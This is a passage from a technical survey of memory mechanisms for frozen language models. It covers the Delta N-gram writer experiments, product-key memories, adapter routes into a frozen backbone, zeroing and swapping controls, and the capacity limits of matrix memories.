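With an empty memory, the model answered two questions correctly. Gradient updates to the same table stored each new fact but nearly always erased the previous one, whereas the trained writer kept all 16 facts. The comparison somewhat favours the writer, because it had been trained on 2,000 episodes of this kind and the gradient method had not.

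With paraphrased questions, the prototype's score stayed at two of 16 even when the name was the same, probably because the prototype read written rows at only about 6% of positions in these questions. The Heron table has the same problem. Training on questions did not solve it, but the training questions all followed fixed templates. Training on more varied questions might help, though some part of the question would still have to lead to a written row.

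The prototype also did worse with longer series of facts. After four writes, it answered 60 of 64 questions correctly. After sixteen, it answered only 19 of 64 correctly, although it had answered 46 correctly right after writing the relevant fact. When Wu replaced an earlier value with a new one, as in the Heron correction, the prototype gave the new value in only five of 16 worlds.

In an earlier version of the prototype, the second write erased two of the 16 old answers. When Wu restored the ten rows for the words of the question template to their earlier state, both answers returned, but the number of correct answers about the new facts fell from 12 to 2. The old and new facts evidently depended on the same few rows.

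### News events and 35,000 writes

To test Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, Wu collected 64 news events from late 2025, each with an earlier and a later report. The system wrote the earlier report to memory, and the model then predicted the rest of the later report from its first 128 tokens. Prediction error was 0.068 nats (natural-log units) per token lower than with an empty memory, which reduces perplexity by about 6.6%. It was 0.024 nats per token lower than with a memory containing a report on a different event, so almost two thirds of the benefit could have come from any news report. The remaining benefit was specific to the event, and also appeared where the first 128 tokens did not repeat the earlier facts.

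After 16 unrelated articles, the gain over an empty memory was still 0.063, and the event-specific part was 0.013. The delta writer's memories were more specific to the event, and it kept 70% of the event-specific part after 16 articles, compared with 54% for the plain writer. But its total gain was smaller, so it predicted the later reports less well.

Wu then gave each writer a much longer series, with 5,000 examples from each of seven tasks on inflecting words in different languages. Both writers completed 35,000 writes without numerical failure, although their training had included at most 32 blocks in a row. Errors could have reinforced themselves in the delta writer, because its targets depend on its own memory.

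The system did not learn the tasks, however. Wu tested 64 questions per task before and after writing that task's examples. Over all seven tasks, the number of correct answers out of 448 fell by 12 with the plain writer and by 7 with the delta writer. Accuracy on the first six tasks then changed by less than one percentage point during the later writes, compared with a loss of 7.3 points for gradient updates to the table. This small change is weak evidence of retention, because the system had learned very little that it could forget. At the end, the two writers answered 125 and 129 questions correctly, while the gradient method answered 255. Even when tested on the exact examples it had written, the system answered only 23% to 25% correctly.

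The delta writer failed on LoCoMo. It wrote each conversation to memory, and the model then received only the question. The model answered all 1,540 questions with "No information available", as it did with an empty memory. With the whole conversation in context, it scored 56.8 out of 100.

Wu's explanation is that the writer learned to store what follows an N-gram and to retrieve it when the same N-gram appears again. This helps the model continue a news story, but the answer to a question begins after the fixed tokens that open the assistant's reply. None of the conversations contained these tokens, so the system never wrote to the 16 rows that the model reads there. The model would have had to use attention to carry the information forward from rows it read earlier in the question. It probably can, since gradient updates to the same table, with the same frozen attention, produced far more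 correct answers on the inflection tasks. A writer trained to make what it stores useful at other positions might therefore do better, but Wu has not yet trained one.

### Eight frequently written rows

Wu also measured drift, the size of the change in the model's internal vectors relative to their original size, on mathematics problems and code unrelated to the tasks. With the plain writer, drift on mathematics after all the writes was 188% at the second layer, where the table enters the model, and 42% at the model's output.

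Almost all of the drift at the second layer came from the eight rows used for a colon followed by a line break. Every example in the seven tasks contained this sequence after the word "Input", and every mathematics problem ended with it after the word "Solution". The system had written to these rows 35,000 times, and their patches had grown to between 4 and 10 times the length of the pretrained rows. The patches reached this size during the first task and then stayed fairly stable, as expected from the averaging rule.

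Setting the eight patches to zero reduced the drift at the second layer from 188% to 2.9%, and at the output from 42% to 19%. But the model's prediction error on the answers to the mathematics problems, which the patches had lowered from 0.904 to 0.846, rose back to 0.902. Wu proposes capping each patch at some multiple of the length of its pretrained row, but has not tested how much of the improvement this would keep. A larger table would not help, because the two phrases share these rows through an identical N-gram, not a collision.

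### Clearing the patch

Deleting the whole patch restores the original model, including any behaviour that the frequently written rows had changed, because the system never altered the pretrained table. (Outputs may differ by rounding errors, because Wu's software computes the patched table slightly differently from the original program.) A separate patch for each user would take up quite a lot of space, though. A conversation of 13,000 to 25,000 tokens produces a patch of 78 to 145 MB before compression, while MemOnce stores 20 MB for 32,000 tokens.

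The plain writer also allows selective removal. Its targets never depend on the patch, so setting some rows to zero afterwards gives the same patch as if the system had never written to them. This makes it easy to remove everything a user has said. Removing only the Heron deadline is not easy, because storing the Heron sentence changes more than a hundred rows, many of which also contain information about Kestrel or other deadlines.

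### Learned addresses

A system can choose rows by meaning instead of exact wording if it learns the keys. Comparing a query with millions of keys is slow, however, and Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019), in *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys*, found a way to avoid most of the comparisons. They build each key from two halves, taken from two short lists. Two lists of 512 half-keys give 512 × 512 = 262,144 combinations, each with its own row. The system also splits the query q into halves q₁ and q₂, and the score of the row with half-keys c and c′ is

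q₁·c + q₂·c′

To find the k best rows, the system finds the k best half-keys in each list and compares only their k² combinations. This takes 1,024 comparisons of half-length vectors, plus the k² sums, instead of 262,144 comparisons of full-length ones. The result is still exact, because if a half-key is not among the best k in its list, at least k rows with the same other half score higher than any row that uses it. In the original design, the rows are weights that stay fixed after training, but two systems from 2026 write to them during use. Both train the table together with the backbone, so neither can simply be added to a trained model as Delta N-gram can.

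*Sparse Delta Memory* (Cabannes, Mazaré and colleagues, 2026) applies the gated delta rule to the 64 best rows for each token and reads from a separately selected 64. This takes about as much arithmetic as an ordinary gated delta memory, but in a model with eight billion parameters, the memory holds 8.0 billion numbers instead of 2.2 million. On RULER, a benchmark of finding information in long texts, the larger memory raised the average score from 34.3% to 50.3%, compared with 61.3% for full attention. The remaining gap is largest when a text contains many similar items. On one such task, Sparse Delta Memory scored 4.7% and full attention 58.0%. Collisions between keys cause part of the gap, since making the keys as distinct as possible raised accuracy about tenfold in a separate test, but accuracy also depended on the size of the memory. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*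 (2026) points out another risk, which is that a model that selects rows separately for writing and reading may read from rows where it did not store the item. Learned addresses should also handle rewording better than hashes do, but the evidence for this is weak. On RULER's two question-answering tasks, Sparse Delta Memory gained only two to four points over the smaller memory.

Zhao and Jones (2026), in *Fast-weight Product Key Memory*, write by gradient descent instead. Their system uses eight of 262,144 rows per token in each memory layer. After each chunk of text, it changes those rows to reduce the squared difference between what the memory returns and what it should return. Like Delta N-gram, it averages the changes when several tokens use the same row. The models were small, with about 112 million parameters before the memory was added, and had trained on sequences of 4,000 tokens.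 They could find six-digit numbers in texts of 128,000 tokens, but usually had to read the text more than once. Accuracy was often below 10% after one reading and often above 50% after two, and further readings raised it above 70%. The system would therefore not work well for a user who mentions the Heron deadline only once. Models that also had unrestricted full attention learned to keep the memory's gate almost closed. Zhao and Jones then had the memory adapt to six kinds of text in turn, such as legal and medical writing, with four million tokens of each. Predictions improved for each kind while the memory was adapting to it, but these gains often disappeared later. At eight rows per token, four million tokens use each row more than 120 times on average, so changing only a few rows at a time does little to protect earlier information over a stream of that length.

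## Feeding stored information back into a frozen model

Delta N-gram wrote whole LoCoMo conversations into its table, but the frozen model answered every question as if the table were empty. Storing a fact does not ensure that a frozen backbone will use it. In pretraining, each layer learned to process the vectors that earlier layers produce, and a vector from a memory may be quite different from those. It may then have no effect, or it may disrupt the rest of the calculation.

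*Prometheus Mind* (Wind, 2026) describes both problems in an attempt to add a memory to a frozen Qwen3-4B. Averaging the embeddings of a fact and adding the result to the model's internal vectors did not change its answers, and neither did a trained projection. Replacing an internal vector near the end of the model with a stored one made the model repeat the same word over and over. A connection trained on the final answers worked for every fact in its training data but for none outside it.

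Wind then added one key and one value to the attention of layer 35 of 36, for the first generated token only. The value was the output embedding of the answer's token, scaled up from a length of about 1 to about 700 to match the model's internal vectors. Because the model uses output embeddings to score the next token, this value favours the right token without any training. The method gave the right answer for seven of eight new facts, while a small trained network that had learned all 68 training facts got none of the eight right. The test was very small, and each value represents only one token, so the method would need an extension to return an answer of several tokens, such as "14 March".

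The model's internal vectors are not ideal as keys either. The vectors for "wife" and "brother" had a cosine similarity of 0.99, so a memory that used them directly could hardly distinguish the two words. Wind trained a projection that reduced the average similarity between distinct words from 0.98 to 0.09.

### Four routes into the model

Training can fit a memory to a frozen model by adjusting an adapter, the small set of trainable weights that connects the two. Backpropagation carries the error through the frozen layers to the adapter without changing those layers.

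The stored information can enter as extra input vectors placed before the question, like the eight memory vectors of Kuratov and colleagues. Every layer then processes them as if they were the embeddings of words. It can also enter as extra keys and values in the attention layers, as in MemOnce, where the question's queries can match them like earlier tokens. A parallel attention layer reads the memory separately and adds the result to the model's internal vector h:

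h ← h + frozen attention(h) + β × memory attention(h)

A gated addition also adds a vector c that the system has read from the memory, but a gate g, computed from h and c, determines how much of each component to add:

h ← h + frozen attention(h) + g × c, where g = sigmoid(W[h, c] + b)

δ-mem's corrections to the query and output of attention are also additions, though without a separate gate of this kind.

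| Route | Trained parts | Access needed | Effect before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra input vectors | A projection from the memory to input embeddings | The model's input vectors | Some, even if the vectors are zero |
| Extra keys and values | Projections to keys and values, shared or separate for each layer | The KV cache | Some, even if the keys and values are zero |
| Parallel attention | Matrices for queries, keys, values and outputs, and the coefficient β | The code of each layer | None if β = 0 |
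| Gated addition | The gate, and the part that reads c | The internal vectors of each layer | Very little if b is strongly negative |

All four routes need gradients through the backbone during training, so only developers who have the model's weights can use them. This excludes customers of a service that accepts only text.

The route may affect how much a memory disrupts the model. Nie and colleagues included EvoEmbedding, which supplies its memory as extra input vectors, in the same test where a full memory made Metis worse at general questions. EvoEmbedding lowered the average score by 18.2 points, while δ-mem left it practically unchanged. The systems also differ in training and in what they store, so the difference can't be attributed to the route alone. δ-mem also recalled very little in the same study, so it may have left the score unchanged because its memory had little influence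 on the model.

Performance also depends on which layers receive the stored information. Lei and colleagues applied δ-mem's corrections to only a third of the layers at a time. The average score on HotpotQA and LoCoMo was 46.7 with the middle third, 44.4 with the first and 44.1 with the last, compared with 48.0 with all layers.

### Starting the connection at zero

Developers often start the connection at zero so that the model at first behaves as it did before. With parallel attention, the memory adds nothing to h when β is zero, but training can still begin because the derivative of the error with respect to β is the dot product of the memory's output with the gradient at h, which is generally not zero. The gradients for the matrices that compute the memory's output all contain the factor β, so these matrices only start to change once β has moved. If the memory's output were also zero,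 neither β nor the matrices would ever change.

A sigmoid gate never closes completely. With b = −4 and W near zero, it lets through about 1.8% of c, which is usually small enough.

Extra keys and values are different, because a key of zeros still attracts attention. Its dot product with any query is 0, and e⁰ = 1, so softmax gives it a share. If the exponentials of the ordinary scores add up to E and the system adds m entries of zeros, the new output is

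E / (E + m) × original output

Suppose one token scores 4 and ten others score 1, so that E is about 82. Adding 64 zero entries shrinks the output of this attention operation to 56% of its original size, and adding 640 shrinks it to 11%. An "empty" memory attached this way can therefore change the model's behaviour considerably.

### Jeong's six adapters

*Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Encoder–Decoder LLMs* (Jeong, 2026) compared six adapters on the same frozen model, the three-billion-parameter Flan-T5-XL. The model's encoder turns the input into one vector per token, and its decoder attends to these vectors while it generates the answer. The system received LoCoMo conversations one turn at a time and wrote each turn to its memory. It then had to answer questions without seeing the conversation again.

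| Adapter | Write | Read | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | Spreads each turn over all the memory vectors | Projects the vectors into extra inputs | 4.2 million |
| Key-value extension | Same as the prefix | Projects the vectors into extra entries for the decoder | 4.2 million |
| Parallel attention | Same as the prefix | Reads with its own attention, scaled by β | 16.8 million |
| Gated branch | Same as the prefix | Reads with its own attention, scaled by a gate | 21.0 million |
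| Hebbian matrix | Adds products of keys and values to a matrix | Multiplies queries by the matrix | 1.0 million |
| Sparse slots | Changes only the best-matching eighth of the vectors | Projects the vectors into extra entries for the decoder | 4.2 million |

The smaller memory had 64 vectors, or a 256×256 matrix for the Hebbian adapter. The larger one had about ten times as many numbers, in 640 vectors or an 810×810 matrix.

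Four of the adapters write in the same way:

P ← 0.95 P + AᵀV

The rows of P are the memory vectors, and V contains a value for each token of the turn. A contains the fraction of each token's value that goes to each row, which depends on how well the token matches the rows.

Jeong trained only the components that read from memory. The matrices that compute what to write kept their random starting values because training them would have required backpropagating through the whole conversation. Random projections keep different inputs distinguishable, but they don't make the system store a deadline more firmly than small talk.

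The memory in the shared-write design may also store much less than its size suggests. Jeong's description implies that the memory starts at zero. In that case every row matches every token equally well, so each write adds the same vector to all the rows. Unless the program breaks this tie, the 640 rows stay identical and hold no more information than one row. The sparse slots can become different from one another because each write changes only some of them, and the Hebbian matrix doesn't have this problem.

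The experiment also tests the four routes less directly than the adapters' names suggest. Jeong simplified the parallel and gated adapters so that they read the memory once, using the encoder's output, and pass the result to the decoder as extra positions. The key-value, Hebbian and slot adapters also give the decoder extra positions. Jeong's summary of the read operations lists the prefix in the same way, although the detailed description places it before the encoder. The six adapters therefore differ mainly in how they write to the memory and read from it.

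### The forgetting curve

A forgetting curve shows how recall changes with the age of the information. For each question, Jeong counted the turns between the oldest evidence needed for the answer and the end of the conversation. The trained system then answered twice, once with its memory intact and once with its memory set to zero. The recall rate is

max(0, F_memory − F_zero) / (1 − F_zero)

where F is the F1 score, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer that runs from 0 to 1. If the answer about Heron scores 0.2 with a zeroed memory and 0.6 with the intact one, the memory has provided half of the possible improvement, and the recall rate is 50%.

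The table gives the recall rates in percent, grouped by the age of the evidence in turns:

| Adapter | 0–31 | 32–63 | 64–127 | 128–255 | 256 or more | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Smaller memory** | | | | | | |
| Prefix | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Key-value extension | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gated branch | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Hebbian matrix | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
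| Sparse slots | 17.2 | 13.9 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 10.5 |
| Parallel attention | 17.9 | 14.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 11.9 |
| **Larger memory** | | | | | | |
| Gated branch | 11.2 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 8.3 |
| Prefix | 10.8 | 10.8 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| Parallel attention | 11.9 | 11.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Sparse slots | 13.9 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 10.2 | 9.7 | 11.0 |
| Hebbian matrix | 15.9 | 11.2 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 11.6 |
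| Key-value extension | 15.6 | 15.6 | 9.7 | 9.7 | 9.7 | 12.1 |

With the smaller memory, three adapters recalled practically nothing, and parallel attention and sparse slots had the highest means. With the larger memory, all six recalled something. Jeong concludes that the Hebbian matrix is the best at this size, but the key-value extension has a slightly higher mean. The ranking depends on how the scores are averaged. Jeong's mean gives all five age groups equal weight, although only 28 of the 639 questions belong to the first group and 395 to the last. If every question has equal weight instead, the Hebbian matrix leads with 10.6%, ahead of the key-value extension with 10.2%. With the smaller memory, weighting questions equally puts the Hebbian matrix (9.3%) ahead of the sparse slots (7.8%) but still behind parallel attention (9.6%).

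These differences are small for an experiment with one training run per adapter. If the prefix did supply extra positions to the decoder, it was almost the same design as the key-value extension, and the gap of about two points between them at the larger size roughly shows how much chance affects the results.

The shape of the curves is also uncertain. Jeong smoothed them so that recall can never rise with a fact's age. Where several neighbouring groups have the same value, the smoothing probably merged them because older facts were recalled better than newer ones. For example, the original values for parallel attention with the smaller memory probably did not fall steadily after 64 turns.

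### Recall and damage

The recall rate includes every improvement but counts any decline as zero. Average F1 scores, which reflect both, can be calculated from Jeong's separate analysis of interference. The unmodified Flan-T5-XL scored 6.4% on the same scale.

| Adapter | Smaller memory, zeroed | Smaller memory, intact | Larger memory, zeroed | Larger memory, intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 4.1 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 10.4 |
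| Key-value extension | 4.1 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 12.7 |
| Gated branch | 3.1 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 8.3 |
| Hebbian matrix | 3.1 | 9.5 | 3.1 | 11.9 |
| Sparse slots | 4.1 | 12.2 | 2.2 | 11.7 |
| Parallel attention | 3.1 | 13.2 | 3.1 | 11.5 |

With their memory intact, the three adapters that collapsed answered almost every question wrongly, including those that the untouched model could partly answer on its own. Jeong attributes the collapse to a lack of capacity, but the stored vectors seem to have disrupted the decoder, because an adapter that had only stored too little should score about as well as it does with a zeroed memory.

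Their size may be the cause. The shared write divides each value among all the rows, so with ten times as many rows, each row receives about a tenth as much. The larger memory would then disturb the decoder less, even if it held no more information. This explanation fits the Hebbian matrix and the sparse slots, which keep their contents within limits at both sizes, but Jeong did not test it. A larger memory did little for the adapters that already worked. Only the Hebbian matrix improved, while parallel attention and sparse slots scored slightly lower.

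Jeong also tested whether the system's knowledge grows over a conversation, using the smaller memory and asking only about sessions it had already processed. After 30 sessions, parallel attention scored 11.0%, the Hebbian matrix 10.6% and the sparse slots 9.7%. Jeong emphasises the gain since the first session, which was largest for the slots at 9.7 points. But the model without a memory, which could not learn from earlier sessions, still gained 5.6 points. The set of questions changes during the conversation, which probably explains a good part of the gains.

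### The decoder-only study

Most current language models have no separate encoder, and their attention layers were trained to use only earlier tokens of the same text. *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Decoder-Only LLMs* (Jeong, 2026) therefore adapts the six designs to a frozen GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. In this version, the prefix, key-value, Hebbian and slot adapters supply extra keys and values to the model's self-attention. The parallel adapter adds an attention layer after each existing one, and the gated branch adds its result to the internal vectors.

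According to the paper, all the main findings held. The same three adapters worked with the smaller memory, all six worked with the larger one, and the ranking for old information did not change. However, the twelve recall scores and seven knowledge-gain figures in the results table all match those in the Flan-T5 study to two decimal places. This can hardly be a coincidence, because GPT-2 is about 24 times smaller than Flan-T5 and has a different architecture. The second study also defines the recall score differently, without dividing by 1 − F_zero, so its recall scores should have differed even if the answers had been identical.

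The table most likely repeats the results of the first study, so it can't count as independent confirmation. It also gives no evidence for Jeong's conjecture that a persistent memory suits decoder-only models better than encoder–decoder models. The paper shows how each adapter could be connected to a decoder-only model, but it is still unknown whether the findings hold for such models.

### How much the pilot study shows

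Jeong presents the Flan-T5 experiment as a pilot study and acknowledges its main limits, which are one backbone, one dataset, small adapters and low scores. Low scores are not unusual for this task, since δ-mem also recalled little of LoCoMo without the conversation in its context. Still, an assistant with an average F1 of 12% would be of little use for recalling details such as a deadline.

Jeong expects much better results from larger models, more data, training the backbone as well, and memories with millions of slots. These are reasonable to try, though training the backbone would give up the advantage of leaving it unchanged. Jeong also argues that a larger memory would not increase the computation per turn. That is true when more history is written to a memory of fixed size, but not when the memory itself grows. In the slot and key-value adapters, the decoder attends to every memory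 vector for each token it generates, so a million slots would be very slow without some kind of search.

### Zeroing and swapping the memory

Comparing a trained memory system with the original frozen model does not isolate the effect of the memory, because training may also have made the system's answers shorter, as it probably did with δ-mem. Zeroing the trained system's memory, as Larson did, is a better control. Both sets of answers then come from the same weights, so any effect of training that does not depend on the memory cancels out.

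In Jeong's adapters, however, zeroing the memory removes more than the stored information. The trained matrices multiply the memory's contents, so they produce zero when the memory is zero, whatever they have learned. The scores in the second table are consistent with this, since three separately trained adapters had exactly the same score with a zeroed memory at each size, and so did the other three. If an adapter had learned to make the decoder answer briefly whenever the memory contained anything, zeroing would remove this effect too, and Jeong's test would count the effect as recall.

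Zeroing a memory can also exaggerate its usefulness, because the model may perform worse with an empty memory than with none. With the larger memory, the gated branch scored 5.2 points higher than its zeroed version but only 1.8 points higher than the untouched model. About two thirds of the 5.2-point gain only offset the harm done by the empty adapter.

A stricter test replaces the memory with one from another conversation. The adapter still receives the usual kind of vectors, and whatever it has learned about answering in general still works, so only the stored facts are wrong. If the score stays high, the improvement did not come from remembering the original conversation.

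A memory can improve a frozen model's results even when what it retrieves contains nothing from the input. In *Does Video Memory Use What It Retrieves?*, Tiwari, Bhalla and colleagues (2026) attached a trained memory to a frozen video model, then replaced what it retrieved with an average of memories from the training data. This average contained nothing from the test videos, but it preserved nearly all the benefit of the correct memory on two datasets and about 70% on a third. Replacing the retrieved memory with zeros did not preserve the benefit. The memory seems to have improved the model's internal vectors in a general way, without supplying information about the particular scene. The same kind of test gave a very different result for SAM 2, an object-tracking model whose memory was part of its original training. Replacing its spatial memory with that of another object reduced the score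 from 0.926 to 0.182.

A small text-based model has passed both tests. In *Consolidator*, Goo, Yun and Jung (2026) gave it examples of an arithmetic rule, then examples of a changed rule, and cleared its context after each set. The model applied the changed rule correctly to a new number in 87.0% of cases. Accuracy was close to chance when the memory was empty or came from an episode with different numbers in the rule. The researchers had frozen everything except a component with about 12,000 parameters, but they had already trained the rest of the model to use a memory, which makes the task easier than adding a memory to a finished model.

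Tests that swap one memory for another need a control, because any disturbance of the memory may change some answers. In a test of robot systems that had to remember a colour, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that swapping in a memory with a different colour changed 14.2% of outcomes. Swapping in another memory with the same colour changed 13.1%, so there was no clear evidence that the robots used the colour itself.

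For the Heron assistant, the most informative swap would use memories of two copies of the same conversation that differ only in the date, 14 March in one and 21 March in the other. If swapping the memories also swaps the assistant's answers, the date must have come from the memory.

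## How many associations a fixed-size memory can hold

An assistant can recall the Heron deadline from a fixed-size memory only if the deadline fits alongside everything else the user has mentioned. The number of associations that fit depends on the memory's size and how accurate the recall has to be.

### Exact recall

A matrix with dᵥ rows and dₖ columns stores values with dᵥ components and uses keys with dₖ components. With the additive write, a key returns its value exactly only if it is perpendicular to all the other keys, and at most dₖ keys can be perpendicular to one another. If the values must also be independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, there can be at most dᵥ of them. The limit is then the smaller of dᵥ and dₖ, so an 8×8 matrix can hold eight such associations exactly.

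A better write rule cannot remove this limit, because the memory's output is linear in the key. Suppose that keys have two components and the memory returns the Heron deadline for (1, 0) and the Kestrel deadline for (0, 1). For the key (0.6, 0.8), it must return 0.6 times the Heron value plus 0.8 times the Kestrel value, which will rarely match the deadline of a third project stored under that key.

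*Quasi Linear Kernel Attention with Infinite Capacity* (Rux, Hertrich and Neumayer, 2026) proves a similar limit for attention without softmax. If each key has L features, such attention can fully separate at most L tokens. With N tokens, the total squared error is at least N − L, so with 16 tokens and eight features, the error is at least half that of a memory that returns nothing. Softmax attention has no such limit, even when keys have only two components, because any number of different keys fit on a circle and, if the query vectors are long enough, softmax gives nearly all the weight to the closest key. However, softmax attention needs a memory that grows with the number of tokens.

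### Picking the right value from a list

A language model rarely needs the exact value, because it only has to pick the candidate, such as a token in its vocabulary, that best matches what the memory returns. An error in the returned vector matters only if it makes a wrong candidate match better than the right one.

This allows a large matrix to hold many more associations. Suppose that a d×d matrix holds n associations, and that the keys and values are random vectors of length about 1. Two such vectors typically overlap by about 1/√d, in either direction. An unrelated association therefore changes a candidate's score by about 1/√d × 1/√d = 1/d, the overlap of the keys times the overlap of the values. These errors are as often negative as positive, so they partly cancel, and n of them add up to only about √n/d. The right candidate scores about 1. With 1,000 associations in a 128×128 matrix,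 a wrong candidate typically scores within 0.25 of zero. The highest of n random scores is about √(2 ln n) times the typical size, or 0.92 in this case, so the right candidate still wins. The limit comes where the highest wrong score reaches 1:

d² = 2n ln n

*Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves that this rough calculation gives the correct threshold for very large matrices. A matrix that ranks the right value first for every key almost certainly exists if d² is larger than 2n ln n by a fixed percentage, and almost certainly doesn't if d² is smaller by a fixed percentage. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) finds the same threshold using methods from statistical physics.

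The table applies the formulas to a 128×128 matrix:

| Requirement | Associations |
|---|---|
| Exact recall of independent values | 128 |
| Right value first for every key, additive write | about 350 |
| Right value first for every key, best possible matrix | about 1,160 |
| Right value in the top 1% of the list for nearly every key, trained matrix | about 2,000 |
| Right value in the top 10% of the list for nearly every key, trained matrix | about 4,000 |

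The numbers are rough except in the first row, because the formulas become accurate very slowly as matrices grow. The networks that Giorlandino and colleagues tested stored more than the formula predicts. The last two rows come from a training method by Barnfield and colleagues that compares the right value with the average of the highest-scoring wrong values. Ranking the right value near the top can be useful if later layers of a model can narrow down the choice.

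The additive write needs four times as many entries as the best matrix, but only because it fails on a few keys. According to Barnfield and colleagues, it already retrieves the right value for a typical key when the matrix is close to the smaller size. In their construction, most of the matrix stores all the associations additively, and a small reserved block corrects the keys that fail. Giorlandino and colleagues attribute the difference to the scores of the right values, which vary so widely with the additive write that some are much higher than necessary and others are too low. The best matrix raises nearly all of them just above the score of the highest-scoring wrong value.

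Both methods need access to all the associations at once, to find which ones fail and adjust them together. An assistant that receives one deadline at a time can't do this unless it also stores the earlier deadlines somewhere else. If it just adds each deadline to the matrix, Heron may be one of the keys that fail to retrieve the right deadline.

### Why recall declines gradually

A fixed-size memory does not suddenly fail when it is full. In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) studied this in Mamba, a language model architecture with a fixed-size memory. They found that Mamba gives each token a short vector nearly perpendicular to those of other tokens. Mamba stores products of these vectors, much like Kohonen's matrix. The contents of a trained model's memory looked meaningless until the researchers translated them back into tokens, which revealed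 the stored pairs.

Their formula for the probability of correct recall is

p ≈ Φ(x − √(2 ln V))

where V is the size of the vocabulary and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The number x increases with the size of the memory and, when there are many associations, decreases roughly as one over the square root of their number. With a vocabulary of 1,024, recall is 90% at x = 5.0 and 10% at x = 2.4. The number of associations therefore has to increase about fourfold for recall to fall from 90% to 10%.

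Koren and colleagues also show that reliable recall requires the number of entries to grow in proportion to the number of associations and to the logarithm of the vocabulary size, and that this growth is enough. A larger vocabulary needs more entries because each value then carries more information.

### The recall task and the S/32 rule

Lindqvist and Orvieto measured capacity in trained networks with a task called multi-query associative recall (MQAR). Each sequence starts with a list of pairs, each a key token and a value token. Keys from the list reappear among filler tokens in the rest of the sequence, and the network must produce the matching value each time. The pairs are new and random in every sequence. In the main tests, the vocabulary had 8,192 tokens, half of them keys and half values, and the sequence was six times as long as the number of pairs.

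One study compared six kinds of matrix memory: plain linear attention, which uses the additive write; two versions with a forget gate; DeltaNet; Gated DeltaNet; and Kimi Delta Attention, which combines the delta rule with a separate forget gate for each component of the key. An ordinary transformer with softmax attention solved every version of the task. The six matrix memories approached similar limits, but those with gates learned more slowly. Of the six, plain linear attention and DeltaNet did best.

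With S entries in the memory, these two recalled about S/32 pairs, whether S was 256, 1,024 or 4,096. Lindqvist and Orvieto then kept S fixed and varied the rest of the network, using plain linear attention. They changed the total number of parameters from 0.27 million to 4.4 million, split the memory into one to 16 matrices, and made some matrices up to four times as long in one direction as in the other. Most versions still recalled about S/32 pairs. The main exceptions were narrow networks with the largest memory and some networks with elongated matrices.

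At a vocabulary of 32,768, capacity fell to about S/36, so each pair needed 12.5% more entries. The rule of Koren and colleagues predicts a decline of roughly this size, because a value is now one of 16,384 tokens instead of 4,096 and takes 14 bits instead of 12, or 17% more.

The researchers then tested the rule on a single layer of the size they used in their language models, which has eight 128×128 matrices, or 131,072 entries. The rule (S/36) predicts about 3,640 pairs. They gradually increased the number of pairs during training to 4,096, in a context of about 16,000 tokens. DeltaNet recalled 3,442 of them and plain linear attention recalled 3,018. Both results are somewhat below the prediction but much higher than the 1,024 pairs that the eight matrices could hold exactly, even if each pair went into only one matrix.

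| Memory | Entries | Vocabulary | Pairs recalled | Entries per pair | Bits per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small networks | 256 | 8,192 | about 8 | 32 | 0.375 |
| Small networks | 1,024 | 8,192 | about 32 | 32 | 0.375 |
| Small networks | 4,096 | 8,192 | about 128 | 32 | 0.375 |
| DeltaNet layer | 131,072 | 32,000 | 3,442 | 38 | 0.37 |
| Linear attention layer | 131,072 | 32,000 | 3,018 | 43 | 0.32 |

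### Bits per entry

The last column is the number of bits recalled divided by the number of entries in the memory. Picking one of 4,096 possible values takes 12 bits, because 2¹² = 4,096. A memory of 1,024 entries recalls about 32 values, or 32 × 12 = 384 bits, which is 384 / 1,024 = 0.375 bits per entry. The figures for the large layer assume, as before, that half of its vocabulary served as values.

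The threshold of Barnfield and colleagues converts to bits per entry in the same way. Each of n associations picks one of n values and so carries log₂ n bits, and n log₂ n / (2n ln n) is about 0.72 bits per entry. Lindqvist and Orvieto's trained networks reached about half of this. The comparison is loose, because the theory requires every answer to be right and assumes random vectors, while Lindqvist and Orvieto counted right answers in networks that had learned their own vectors.

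This is a wasteful way to store facts. At two bytes per entry, the memory of 1,024 entries takes up 2,048 bytes, while a plain list of the same 32 keys and values would need 96 bytes. But the network can read the matrix in one multiplication, without a search.

### Copying text

Capacity was similar when the networks had to copy a sequence of random tokens. They reproduced about S/30 tokens correctly, and the six kinds of memory differed by no more than about 6%. Larger differences appeared when Lindqvist and Orvieto had single layers with 131,072 entries copy 4,096 random tokens:

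| Memory | Tokens copied correctly | Forget gates |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 3,743 | none |
| DeltaNet | 3,701 | none |
| Gated DeltaNet | 3,605 | one per matrix |
| Gated linear attention | 3,428 | one per matrix |
| Gated linear attention | 2,738 | one per key component |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 1,988 | one per key component |

The two weakest memories learned to forget too much. In Kimi Delta Attention, 44% of the key components lost half their contents in less than one token, which made that part of the memory practically useless for this task. The share was 31% in the other memory. The number of entries is therefore only a rough upper limit on how much a memory will hold after training.

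The write rule also affected which tokens the networks copied most accurately. In the smaller networks, memories with the delta rule copied the last 16 tokens 1.41 times as accurately as the first 16, while plain linear attention copied the first 16 slightly more accurately. Better recall of recent items would help with the change to 21 March, but not with a deadline the user mentioned once, weeks ago.

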